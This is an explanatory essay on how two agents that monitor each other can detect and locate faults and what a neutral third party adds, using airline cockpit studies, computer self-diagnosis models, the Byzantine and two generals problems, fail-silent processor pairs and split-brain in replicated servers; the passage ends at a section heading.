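# Mutual monitoring between two agents, and what a neutral third party adds

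## What two agents that watch each other need to know

In mutual monitoring, two agents check each other, and each may act on what it finds. The agents can be people, computers, companies or language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text). Designers pair agents because an agent is often a poor judge of its own mistakes, and because a partner is already present when something breaks. However, the two agents can often tell that something has gone wrong but not which of them caused it, and as long as nothing goes wrong, neither has much evidence of how closely the other is checking. Designers therefore often add a third party, and then have to decide what it must be like and who checks it.

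On an airliner, the pilot flying controls the aircraft, while the pilot monitoring follows its path and speaks up about deviations. Both watch the instruments and each other. Each needs to know whether the other is awake, able and on the job. When they disagree, they need to know which of them is wrong. It also helps each to know how well the other is watching, because that determines how far they can rely on each other to catch the next mistake.

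### Detecting, locating and repairing a fault

A fault here is any condition in which an agent departs from what its task requires. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats faults, errors and failures as separate threats to a system, but one broad term is enough for two agents that watch each other.

Fault detection means establishing that at least one agent is faulty, and fault location means establishing which one. If the captain's altimeter reads 5,000 feet and the first officer's reads 5,400, the pilots know that at least one is wrong, but they can't tell which from the two readings alone. Airliners also carry standby instruments. If the standby altimeter reads 5,000 feet, the pilots have a reason to distrust the first officer's display, as long as the standby doesn't share a defect with the captain's. Even if the captain's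 and first officer's altimeters agreed, both could be wrong, since a single cause can shift two instruments by the same amount.

An agent may have to locate a fault just to tell whether the other agent is working. For example, a pilot who gets no answer over the intercom may have an unconscious colleague or a dead headset.

A pair of reports from July 2013 shows how detection can fail at the last step. They appear in the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), written by airline, union and government specialists. The first officer of an Airbus A320 re-entered the takeoff data after a runway change and mistakenly changed the flap setting from 3 to 1. The captain, with his hand on the flap lever, was right to doubt the setting, but he checked it with the first officer, who had made the error. The first officer glanced at the data, probably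 at the lines for the wrong runway, and confirmed the setting, and they took off with the error uncorrected.

Repair means restoring a faulty agent or taking over its work. In a cockpit, one pilot can do this by speaking up, correcting a setting or taking the controls from the other. Repair depends on locating the fault correctly, because a pilot who overrules a colleague who was right makes things worse. It also depends on a willingness to act. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) found that captains in the monitoring role caught 27.9 percent of the flying pilot's deviations from procedure, while first officers caught only 12.1 percent. The first officers may have noticed just as many, but a junior pilot has to consider whether frequent corrections, mostly of minor deviations, will make the cockpit tense.

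### Why watching is hard to observe

Watching quality is the probability that a monitor would notice a fault if one occurred, so it is hard to measure when no fault occurs. Pilots who handle the controls badly during landing feel the result at once, but they usually get no such feedback when they stop watching the altitude, because the autopilot levels the aircraft where it should whether or not anyone is looking. The Flight Safety Foundation lists the lack of feedback about most lapses among the main barriers to good monitoring, because it lets pilots' habits decay without their knowing it. The other pilot has the same difficulty judging the monitor, since when faults are rare, an uneventful flight is nearly as likely with an inattentive monitor as with an attentive one.

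In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, the economist David Rahman (2010) gives the example of airport inspectors at an X-ray machine, whose job is to pay attention. He points out that only the inspectors can know whether they are studying the suitcases or daydreaming. Even they may not know, as the captain of the A320 found. He was sitting next to his colleague when the error happened, and wrote afterwards that he had watched his colleague load the data, "thinking that I was verifying it at the same time".

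Measurements from outside the pair support this. Berman rode in the spare cockpit seat on 60 ordinary airline flights, tried to write down every deviation from procedure, however small, and recorded 899. The crews caught or at least discussed 35 percent of the deviations in primary procedures such as configuring the aircraft, but only 6 percent of the deviations in monitoring itself. Pilots skipped a required verification 113 times, and the crew caught only one of these omissions. Dismukes and Berman also traced the consequences on about half of the flights, where 89 percent of the deviations had no visible result beyond a slightly weaker safeguard. So a partner usually misses a lapse in monitoring, and the lapse usually leaves no evidence to find later.

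A pilot may notice a missing callout and let it pass as harmless, so 6 percent, the share that crews acted on, is a lower bound on the share they noticed. Researchers who recorded fewer trivial departures, or who worked in a simulator, reported higher overall rates than the 18 percent that Dismukes and Berman found. Measured against the number of opportunities for error, the pilots' error rate was probably well under one percent. All of the study's figures depend on what Berman noticed from the spare seat.

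Airlines require spoken callouts partly because they give some evidence of monitoring. For example, a monitoring pilot who says "one thousand to go" as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude has probably looked at the altimeter. But this evidence is weaker than it seems. Responding to a checklist item without looking at it was one of the two most common deviations from checklist procedure on Berman's flights, and those two made up nearly half of the total. The altitude call is also due shortly before an automatic chime, and until the chime sounds, the pilot flying cannot tell whether the other pilot has forgotten the call or is about to make it.

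A monitor can also look at a display without noticing that it is wrong. In a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation, a cockpit display showed a false indication during the climb. The experimenters had told the pilots to report anything abnormal. A third of the pilots never looked straight at the display. The others did, but none of the pilots reported the fault. An eye-tracker or a log of callouts can therefore show that a monitor carried out its checks, but not how well it notices faults. To measure that, someone has to know that there was a fault to find.

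### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The claim under examination has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, two agents can never verify how well either watches the other, no matter how many messages, tests or records they exchange. In the weak form, they cannot verify this fully without assuming something about at least one of them, for instance that it is honest or in working order.

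A single counterexample would refute the strong form of the claim, and the cockpit may provide one. The pilot flying could deliberately announce a wrong altitude to test whether the other pilot objects. This is a planted error, a fault that a tester knowingly introduces to see whether a monitor reports it. If the other pilot objects ten times out of ten, the pilot flying has learned something about the other pilot's monitoring without a third party.

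The same test does not refute the weak form, because its result depends on the tester having planted the errors competently and the colleague not having guessed that a test was under way. Anyone else who wants to use the score, including the colleague, has to take the tester's word for it. Even the tester gets only a partial result, since planting ten wrong altitudes reveals little about whether the colleague would notice a wrong flap setting. Refuting the weak form would require a procedure that reveals how well both members watch while allowing that either or both might be broken or lying.

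The claim therefore depends largely on what "verify" means. Two agents might show how well they watch each other to the satisfaction of one of them, both, or an outsider who has to decide whether to rely on them, and they might show this for one kind of fault or for all. The following eight cases test both forms of the claim on pairs ranging from two linked computers to two AI companies.

### What "neutral" can mean

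A neutral third party is a person, machine or procedure outside the pair that has no stake in the verdict and does not fail for the same reasons as either agent. People who ask for someone neutral often also want a third party that has information neither agent holds and that neither agent can alter. A third party can have some of these properties without the others.

A monitor who sees everything can still give an unreliable verdict if they have a stake in it. Rahman imagines a firm in which one person works and another both monitors the work and owns the firm. The worker's pay comes out of the monitor's pocket after the work is done, so unless the two expect to deal with each other again, the monitor gains by never confirming that the worker made an effort. A monitor who had no stake when appointed can also acquire one later. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (2020) considers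 a monitor who finds evidence of wrongdoing and accepts money from the guilty agent to hide or destroy it.

Air traffic control also shows the value and limits of a third party that is independent of the pair's causes of failure. The group behind the Flight Safety Foundation guide analysed 188 reports of monitoring errors filed by pilots at one large US airline. The monitoring pilot eventually caught the resulting error in a third of the incidents, and a controller caught it in another third. The reports cover only flights on which monitoring had already failed and a pilot chose to report it, so they don't give a rate for flying in general. A controller does not share the cockpit's distractions but can add to them. In one report from March 2013, a controller changed the landing runway when the aircraft was close to its assigned altitude. The captain turned to the flight computer and the charts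 to deal with the change, and the aircraft sank below that altitude.

Controllers also have their own information, because they track aircraft from the ground and know which clearance they gave. An observer in the spare seat has much less of this advantage, because they see the same displays as the pilots, but they aren't flying and can give their full attention to watching. In line operations safety audits, airlines have trained observers ride on scheduled flights and rate the crews. Over more than 15,000 observations, they judged monitoring and cross-checking poor or marginal in about 22 percent of crews. Crews whose monitoring was rated poor before takeoff went on to average 2.1 mismanaged errors a flight, compared with 0.7 for crews rated good. However, the Flight Safety Foundation warns that fatigue or overload could cause both the poor monitoring and the errors. Someone who plants an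 error has a different kind of private information, the right answer, which is no longer an advantage once the monitor learns it too.

Immunity from alteration is easiest to see in simple devices. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture in economics, mentions the spikes in car parks that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. A driver cannot bribe or persuade the spikes, and they have no stake in who leaves. They also have no information about the driver, so they treat a thief and a lost visitor the same way. When the agents are computers, one that can repair its partner may also be able to overwrite the partner's records, or the program that judges between the two.

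### The regress of monitors

A third party may need watching too. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who will guard the guards themselves, in a satire about husbands who set guards over their wives. Some five centuries earlier, in Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz compares the two views and extends Juvenal's. A second level of guards must watch the first, a third must watch the second, and so on, and since nobody has an infinite supply of guards, enforcement looks impossible. In 1972, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked the same question about firms. If a firm appoints a monitor to keep its workers from shirking, who will monitor the monitor? This is the regress of monitors, the problem that whoever checks a monitor seems to need a checker too. Mutual monitoring seems to avoid the regress, because two agents that check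 each other form a circle, the smallest possible one, and need no further monitor. Hurwicz describes a circle of three guards, in which the first watches both the treasure and the third guard. He says it works if watching makes the guards truthful, but this assumes a quality of watching that two agents have trouble establishing.

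## Two computers that test each other

Computer engineers took up mutual monitoring in the 1960s, when machines became too complex for technicians to trace every fault by hand. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) proposed dividing a computer into units that test one another. They expected the next generation of machines to consist of single-chip units, each with several hundred active components and enough computing power to run such tests. The work appeared in a journal in 1967, and engineers call it the PMC model, after the three researchers' initials.

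In the model, each test produces a report that the tested unit is either working or faulty. A working unit always reports correctly on the unit it tests. A faulty unit may give either report, whatever state the other unit is in. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) explains that a central entity outside the system, rather than the units themselves, collects all the reports and works out which units are faulty. A pair in this model therefore already has a third party, which reads the reports but does not test the units.

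These assumptions overstate how reliable working units are, since a real test can miss a fault. They also allow for worse behavior from faulty units than is likely, since a broken computer rarely gives the most misleading report possible. Allowing for the worst case is useful because a conclusion that holds whatever a faulty unit reports will hold however the unit is broken.

### What two units can establish

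Suppose units A and B test each other. There are four possible pairs of reports, and what each pair implies depends on how many units could be faulty.

| A's report on B | B's report on A | If at most one unit is faulty | If both may be faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | Both work | Both work, or both are faulty |
| Faulty | Working | B is faulty | B is faulty, and A may be too |
| Working | Faulty | A is faulty | A is faulty, and B may be too |
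| Faulty | Faulty | A or B is faulty | A, B or both are faulty |

Suppose at most one of the two units is faulty. If both reports are favourable, both units work, because a working unit would have reported a faulty partner. If A reports a fault in B while B reports that A is working, B is faulty, because if A were faulty, B would be working and would have reported A's fault. If each reports a fault in the other, one of them is faulty, but the reports are not enough to tell which.

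If both units may be faulty, two favourable reports don't prove that either is working, because two faulty units can each report that the other is working. But if A reports that B is faulty and B reports that A is working, then B must be faulty, though A may be faulty too. If B were working, its report would be true, so A would be working and A's report that B is faulty would be true, which is a contradiction.

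Zhu (2017), in *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems*, points out that in a system of any size, the units can produce any set of reports if all of them are faulty, so no set of reports can rule out that every unit is faulty. To locate faults, engineers therefore have to assume a limit on how many units are faulty at once. They have to base this limit on something other than the tests, for instance on records of how often such units break and an argument that no single cause is likely to break several together.

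Outside knowledge of this kind can also help when each unit reports a fault in the other. Suppose that one in a hundred units of A's type is faulty at any time, compared with one in a thousand of B's type, and that the two types break independently. Suppose also that faulty units of both types are equally likely to report a fault in a working partner. If only one unit is faulty, it is then about ten times as likely to be A as B. A technician with one spare would sensibly replace A first, but this choice is based on the histories of many other units and will sometimes be wrong.

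The units can't settle the matter between themselves either. If A is working, its test result is correct and B is faulty. But a faulty A may report the same result, so A can rely on the result only if it has already confirmed that it is working. Exchanging more messages doesn't help, since a faulty unit may send the same messages as a working one.

In *A theory of diagnosability of digital systems* (1976), Barsi, Grandoni and Maestrini tried a milder assumption about faulty units, intended to realistically model units with considerable computing power. Lin, Hung and colleagues explain the reasoning in *A Local Diagnosis Algorithm for Hypercube-like Networks under the BGM Diagnosis Model* (2022). A test of such a unit consists of a long series of inputs, each with an expected response. If the tested unit is faulty, at least one response should differ from the expected one, even if the tester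 is also faulty. The model therefore assumes that a faulty unit always reports another faulty unit as faulty, but may report a working unit as either working or faulty.

Under this assumption, a favourable report is always true. Two favourable reports now prove that both units work, with no assumed limit on the number of faults. If only one unit is reported faulty, that unit is faulty and the other works. If each reports a fault in the other, A, B or both may still be faulty. The new assumption adds nothing when at most one unit is faulty, because no faulty unit then tests another. It is also doubtful for two units of the same design, since a design error may cause the tester to accept the wrong response that the same error produces in its partner.

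### Adding a third unit

Adding a third unit, C, makes it possible to identify a faulty unit, as long as at most one of the three is faulty. Three tests are enough if A tests B, B tests C and C tests A.

| State of the ring | A's report on B | B's report on C | C's report on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Working | Working | Working |
| A is faulty | Either | Working | Faulty |
| B is faulty | Faulty | Either | Working |
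| C is faulty | Working | Faulty | Either |

"Either" marks the reports that come from the faulty unit. No two rows can produce the same set of reports. For example, C reports a fault in A if A is faulty but not if B is, while B's report on C distinguishes a faulty A from a faulty C. The four rows cover seven of the eight possible sets of reports. The eighth, in which all three units report a fault, can occur only if at least two units are faulty.

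If at most one unit in the ring is faulty, a favourable report always means that the tested unit works. Either the tester works and its report is correct, or the tester is the one faulty unit and the tested unit must work. Because the tested unit works, it can be trusted if it reports a fault in the next unit. The reader can therefore find the faulty unit quickly by going round the ring until a favourable report is followed by an unfavourable one, which identifies the faulty unit.

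*The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) states a general condition that Dahbura and Masson proved in 1984. When neighbouring units all test each other, their reports can distinguish two explanations of which units are faulty only if some unit that works under both explanations is linked to a unit that is faulty under only one. If the explanations are "only A is faulty" and "only B is faulty", neither A nor B works under both, so an outsider has to test A or B to distinguish them.

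A third computer that tests neither of the other two cannot help identify which of them is faulty. Suppose A and B test each other, A also tests C, and C tests nothing. If A and B each report a fault in the other and A reports that C is working, the faulty one may still be A or B. A's report on C is not evidence that A works, since a broken A could have given the same report.

Preparata and colleagues found how these requirements grow with the number of faults. Let t be the largest number of units that may be faulty at once, and n the number of units in the system. To locate every fault from one round of tests, a system must meet two conditions:

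- n ≥ 2t + 1, so that the working units outnumber the faulty ones;
- at least t other units test each unit.

One fault therefore requires three units with one tester each, two faults require five with two testers each, and three faults require seven with three testers each.

The proof of the first condition extends the pair's problem to 2t units. Suppose t of them work and t are faulty. The working units report that every unit in their own group works and every unit in the other group is faulty. The faulty units may likewise report that their own group works and the other is faulty. Because the groups are the same size and their reports mirror each other, someone reading the reports can't tell which group is right. A pair that disagrees is the case t = 1.

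Adding one more working unit and having all the units test each other breaks the symmetry. There are now at least t + 1 working units, and they all report each other as working. When each unit in a closed loop reports the next one as working, the units in the loop are either all working or all faulty. A loop of t + 1 units is too large to be all faulty, so the reader can trust its members' reports on the other units.

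The second condition is needed because a unit's testers may all be faulty. If fewer than t units test B and all of them are faulty, there is no reliable report on B, and B could also be faulty without the total exceeding the limit of t.

These conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. In *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, Hakimi and Amin (1974) proved that they are sufficient if no two units test each other, and found the further requirements for systems in which some do. The ring of three works because each unit tests only the next, so no two test each other. The arrangement in which C tests nothing meets both conditions but fails, because A and B test each other and no other unit tests either of them.

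Engineers who can replace units between rounds of testing need fewer tests. In a ring of five units where up to two may be faulty, each unit has only one tester, so a single round may not reveal every fault. If the first unit is faulty, its favourable report on the second is worthless. But Preparata and colleagues showed that a technician can always identify at least one faulty unit from the reports, replace it and run the tests again. The system still needs at least 2t + 1 units, where t is the largest number that may be faulty, so this method doesn't help a pair that disagree. If a technician replaces A with a good spare and repeats the tests, the spare is a third unit.

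The milder assumption of Barsi, Grandoni and Maestrini can reduce the number of units needed, but only in larger systems. The condition that Lin and colleagues prove implies that four units that all test each other can locate two faults, where the PMC model requires five, because two faulty units can no longer report each other as working. Locating a single fault still takes at least three units.

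### When two faulty units outvote a third

All conclusions from the ring of three depend on at most one unit being faulty. If A and B are both faulty, A may report that B is working and B may report that C is faulty, while C correctly reports that A is faulty. In the table, these reports indicate a fault in C, even though C is the only unit that works.

Something similar happened on XL Airways Germany flight 888T in November 2008. The Airbus A320 had three sensors for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The flight computers compared the three readings and rejected any that differed too much from the other two, which works if only one sensor can fail at a time.

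France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that workers had rinsed the aircraft with water three days before the flight without covering the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze at altitude, and their vanes stuck at nearly the same angle. The third sensor still worked, but as the aircraft slowed and its angle of attack rose, the computers rejected the correct reading because it differed from the two frozen ones. The crew were doing an improvised low-speed check at low altitude and expected the automatic stall protection to take over. It did not, because the computers were using the frozen values. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea off the French coast, killing all seven people on board.

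The vote was only part of the cause, since the crew had chosen to fly the check too low to leave much room for recovery. But the accident shows that a third party can be working and neutral and still fail to settle a disagreement. The third sensor worked and had no stake in the result, but the vote assumed that the other two would not fail together, and a single rinse caused both to fail. A fourth sensor of the same kind would have helped only if it had stayed dry.

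### Why a liar can make four parties necessary

The ring of three locates one fault, but *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows that three parties cannot cope with one liar. In the paper, generals camped around an enemy city communicate only by messenger. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, but any of them may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the one he gave.

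A commander gives orders to two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant receives the order "attack", but the second tells him that the commander said "retreat". If the second lieutenant is the traitor and is lying about the order, the first must attack, because the commander is loyal. If the commander is the traitor, he may have sent each lieutenant a different order. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same argument, the second lieutenant must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

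A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, the two loyal ones each have two true copies of the commander's order and one false copy. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and report their orders truthfully, so they all have the same three orders and make the same choice. In general, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

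This result was surprising because people had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, according to a note on an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport. The faulty part does not have to be malicious. Lamport and colleagues give the example of an input device that puts a weak signal on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Working processors may then start from different inputs, which makes a majority vote on their outputs unreliable.

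The two bounds differ mainly because of who receives the reports. In the PMC model, a faulty unit can give a false report, but it gives that report once, to a single reader outside the system. A traitorous general can tell one colleague "attack" and another "retreat", and no outsider sees both messages. A working unit in the PMC model can also test its neighbour and always gets the right answer, while a loyal lieutenant cannot test the commander and has to rely on the messages. Finally, the units' reader has to identify the faulty unit, while the generals only have to act together, which they may do without learning who lied.

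If signatures cannot be forged, three generals are enough to cope with one traitor. The lieutenants pass on the commander's signed orders, and neither can fake one. If the commander signs "attack" for one and "retreat" for the other, both lieutenants soon hold both orders and know that he is the traitor. They can still act together by following a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating whenever the orders conflict. Signatures partly replace a neutral record, because a signed message reads the same to everyone who receives it.

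The Byzantine generals problem is trivial for two generals, as Lamport and colleagues remark in a footnote. If one is a traitor, only one loyal general remains, so no two loyal generals can disagree. This does not help a pair that wants to check each other, because the lieutenant can follow his order without knowing whether the commander who sent it is loyal.

### Where two are enough

Two computers are enough to detect a fault if the designer doesn't need to know which one is faulty. *Implementing fail-silent nodes for distributed systems* (Brasileiro, Ezhilchelvan and colleagues, 1996) defines a fail-silent node as one that either works correctly or stops producing output after it detects an internal failure. In the conventional version, two processors run the same program on the same inputs in step with each other. A comparator lets their outputs through as long as they match and blocks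 them at the first mismatch.

The mismatch corresponds to the row of the table in which each unit reports a fault in the other. It no longer matters which of them is right, because both processors stop, including the one that still works. If each processor has the same small chance of failing on a given day, the pair will stop about twice as often as a single processor would fail. That is acceptable where producing no output is safe or another pair can take over the work, but much less so for a machine that must keep running with no replacement.

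The arrangement also depends on the two processors not making the same mistake. *Diagnosabilities of Regular Networks* (Chang, Chang and Chen, 2004) describes a model in which an arbitrator gives two processors the same task and compares their results. The model assumes that the results will match if both processors work and differ otherwise. Two processors with the same design error can violate this assumption by producing the same wrong result, which the arbitrator will not detect.

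The Boeing 737 MAX shows why comparing two sensors matters. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose. Its new flight-control function, MCAS, pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high, but it used only one sensor on each flight. Indonesian investigators found that on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. In March 2019, an erroneous reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

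On both flights, comparing the two sensors' readings would have revealed that something was wrong, but Boeing had used the pair as a single sensor for this purpose. It had intended every MAX to warn its pilots when the sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

In the redesign that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020, the flight-control computers compare the two sensors. If the readings differ by more than a threshold, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. This makes MCAS a fail-silent function. The software does not need to determine which sensor is wrong, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The comparison would still miss an error if both sensors drifted together. The European regulator pressed for a third source of angle-of-attack data,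 and Boeing agreed to develop one that calculates the angle from other measurements. It is less likely to fail for the same reason as the first two because it does not rely on another vane of the same kind.

### Who checks the comparator?

*Efficient schemes for constructing reliable computing nodes in distributed systems*, a patent on fail-silent pairs, describes the conventional design as having a reliable clock to keep the two processors in step and a reliable comparator to check them. This shifts trust from the processors to a smaller device, the comparator, and if that breaks, nothing prevents wrong output from getting through. Brasileiro and colleagues' version needs no special hardware because the processors run software to stay in step and check each other. However, whoever receives the output must ignore anything that only one processor has approved, or a faulty processor could simply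 skip the check.

Suppose the comparator has a single output wire, which carries 0 while the processors agree and 1 when they differ. If the wire gets stuck at 0, the comparator can no longer raise an alarm. Since the processors nearly always agree, a stuck wire looks the same as a healthy one, just as an inattentive pilot looks the same as an attentive one on an uneventful flight. An engineer could test the wire from time to time by feeding the comparator two different values and checking for the alarm, but this interrupts the work, and the wire may break right after a test.

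A self-checking comparator solves this by using its normal inputs as tests. *Novel area-time efficient static CMOS totally self-checking comparator* (1993) states that for any single fault in the comparator, at least one normal input must reveal it, and the comparator must give no wrong output before that happens. The paper's design has only eight transistors.

The usual design, the two-rail checker, represents each value on two wires that should always carry opposite signals. To compare two processors, the designer puts each output bit from the first processor on one wire and the inverse of the second processor's corresponding bit on the other. The two wires carry the same signal only if the processors disagree.

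The basic module takes two of these pairs and combines them into one. Call the wires of the first pair a and a′, and those of the second b and b′. The module's two outputs are:

- first output = (a AND b) OR (a′ AND b′)
- second output = (a AND b′) OR (a′ AND b)

Each of the four combinations of normal inputs relies on a different AND gate, a part of the circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1.

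| First pair (a, a′) | Second pair (b, b′) | Correct output | Gate that must produce the 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | a AND b |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | a AND b′ |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | a′ AND b |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | a′ AND b′ |

If either input pair carries two equal signals, the output pair does too, which serves as the alarm. A fault inside the module produces the same alarm on normal inputs. If the gate for a AND b is stuck at 0, the top row gives 0, 0 instead of 1, 0. If it is stuck at 1, the two middle rows give 1, 1 instead of 0, 1. A break in an output wire also shows up, because each wire has to switch between 0 and 1 in normal operation. Itoh and Nakamichi, who built larger checkers from trees of these modules, note that four test patterns are enough to detect any fault in a module.

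A long run without an alarm is therefore evidence that this monitor is working, as long as the inputs have varied. This holds only for the physical faults that the designers considered, such as stuck or broken wires, and only if faults occur one at a time, with enough varied input between them to reveal each fault before the next occurs.

Without that variety, a fault can stay hidden. *Fault secure property versus strongly code disjoint checkers* warns that the last checker in a larger system can lose its ability to reveal its own faults if the circuits before it do not supply a suitable range of inputs. Suppose a machine is idle for a long time and its outputs never change, so that only the bottom row of the table occurs. The gate for a AND b could be stuck at 0 for months unnoticed. If one of the processors later breaks and the first pair becomes 1, 1 while the second is 1, 0, a working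 module would output 1, 1 and raise the alarm. The broken one outputs 0, 1, which is a normal signal, so the wrong result goes through.

A device also has to read the last pair of wires and shut off the output when they carry the same signal. If that device is broken, the comparator's alarm has no effect. Designers can make it very simple, such as a switch that passes power only while it receives a normal signal, so that most faults in it also cut the power. Someone still has to test the switch before the machine goes into service.

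## Two servers joined by one link

The two processors in a fail-silent pair sit side by side, and the comparator receives the output of both. Two servers that monitor each other across a network may not receive each other's output, because the link between them can fail too. In a common arrangement, one server, the primary, handles users' requests and copies every change in its data to the other, the standby, which takes over if the primary fails. Each server regularly sends the other a short signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is running. If several heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, the receiver treats the other server as failed.

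When a server stops receiving heartbeats from its partner, the partner may have crashed, the link may have broken, or the partner may be so overloaded that its heartbeats are late. Waiting longer rules out short delays, but it also leaves users without service for longer after a real crash, and no wait is long enough to tell a crashed partner from a broken link.

### How both servers take over

Suppose a bank keeps the balance of a joint account, $100, on both servers.

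1. The link breaks while both servers are working.
2. The standby stops receiving heartbeats and takes over as primary.
3. The old primary also stops receiving heartbeats, treats the standby as dead and carries on.
4. One account holder withdraws $80 through the old primary, and the other withdraws $80 through the new one. Each server approves the withdrawal because its own copy shows $100.
5. When the link recovers, each copy shows $20, but the bank has paid out $160.

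Engineers call this split-brain. The database researcher Jim Gray gave a similar example in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. In his example, the phone line between two computers is broken, and each computer pays out $10 because it treats the other as down.

Restoring the link doesn't reconcile the servers' data. If the servers keep only the latest balance, one withdrawal is lost from the records. If they apply both withdrawals, the balance is correctly −$60, but it is too late to refuse the second customer. Arithmetic can't resolve some conflicts, such as when the two copies of a customer's record show different new addresses, and a person may have to choose between them.

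No rule for the two servers avoids this problem if the service has to survive a crash of either one. The standby must take over when the primary crashes, and since a cut link looks the same to the standby, it will take over in that case too. The primary must carry on when the standby crashes, so it will also carry on when the link is cut. A designer can prevent split-brain by allowing only one particular server to work alone, but then the service stops whenever that server does. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) cites a general theorem by Gilbert and Lynch that while a network is split, a designer can keep the service available or the data consistent, but not both.

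### The two generals

Gray used a puzzle about two generals in 1978 to show why the servers can't solve this by confirming every message. Both generals are loyal, unlike some of the Byzantine generals, and only their messenger is unreliable.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose, so neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. General A sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn. The enemy may capture the messenger on the way, so A can't rely on the plan until B confirms it. B sends the messenger back with a confirmation, but B doesn't know whether it arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. A therefore has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

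To prove that no number of messages is enough, suppose that some plan works, and choose one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that neither general attacks alone, the other must attack even if the last message is lost. The plan would therefore work without that message, which contradicts the choice of a plan that needs the fewest. The only plan left is one with no messages, but then B never hears about the attack. The generals therefore can't attack even if every message arrives.

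Halpern and Moses explain this result using common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. They proved that if a plan guarantees a joint attack, the attack must be common knowledge when it happens. But each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first message, B knows about the plan. After the reply, A knows that B knows. After the third message, B knows that A knows that B knows. Since the levels never end, no finite number of messages can make the plan common knowledge.

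Their general theorem is that when messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages. For example, if both generals can see the same clock, the time becomes common knowledge without a messenger.

Uncertain timing causes the same trouble even if every message arrives. Suppose a message sent at time t has no timestamp and arrives either immediately or exactly ε seconds later. The sender can't be sure the receiver has it until t + ε. The receiver doesn't know which delay occurred, so the next level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes until t + 2ε. The kth level takes until t + kε, so the pair never completes them all. If the delay were known exactly, the message would become common knowledge as soon as that delay had passed.

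Halpern and Moses point out that the theorem concerns only actions that must happen at exactly the same moment, and that many systems can manage without such exact timing. The generals can also make a joint attack very likely if they give up certainty. If each messenger independently has a 10 percent chance of capture, and A sends five and then attacks regardless, the chance that B misses the plan is 1 in 100,000. Servers with one link gain much less from repeating a message, since a cut link loses every copy.

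### Knowing that the other is watching

The same argument applies to two agents that want to assure each other that they are watching. Suppose each heartbeat from server A includes the number of the last heartbeat that A received from B. When B reads that A received number 41, B knows that A was listening at that point. A doesn't know that B knows this until B confirms it, and B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. However many confirmations they exchange, the sender of the last one doesn't know whether it arrived. A's report also stays true even if A stops listening right after sending it, so B can't use it to tell whether A is still listening.

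This matters less if B only wants to rely on A, because B then needs to know that A is watching, but not that A knows that B knows. The higher levels matter when each agent's choice depends on the other's, for instance if watching takes a lot of resources and neither will watch unless it is certain the other will too. Like the generals, both agents could be willing to watch and still never start.

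The theorem therefore gives only limited support to the strong form of the claim. It rules out complete shared certainty over an unreliable link, but leaves open whether each agent could learn a lot about how well the other watches. In any case, an acknowledgement, like a pilot's callout, is only weak evidence of that.

A third party can help even by telling the pair only what both already know. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have known at once that the mud was his, so she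 must be muddy too. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both say yes.

Without the announcement, Alice would have learned nothing from Bob's first "no", because he might have seen no mud. The father could not have solved this by telling each child in secret, because neither would have known what the other had heard. A computer that sends the same notice to two servers is closer to a father telling each child separately, because either copy may arrive late or not at all.

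### Adding a witness and cutting off the suspect

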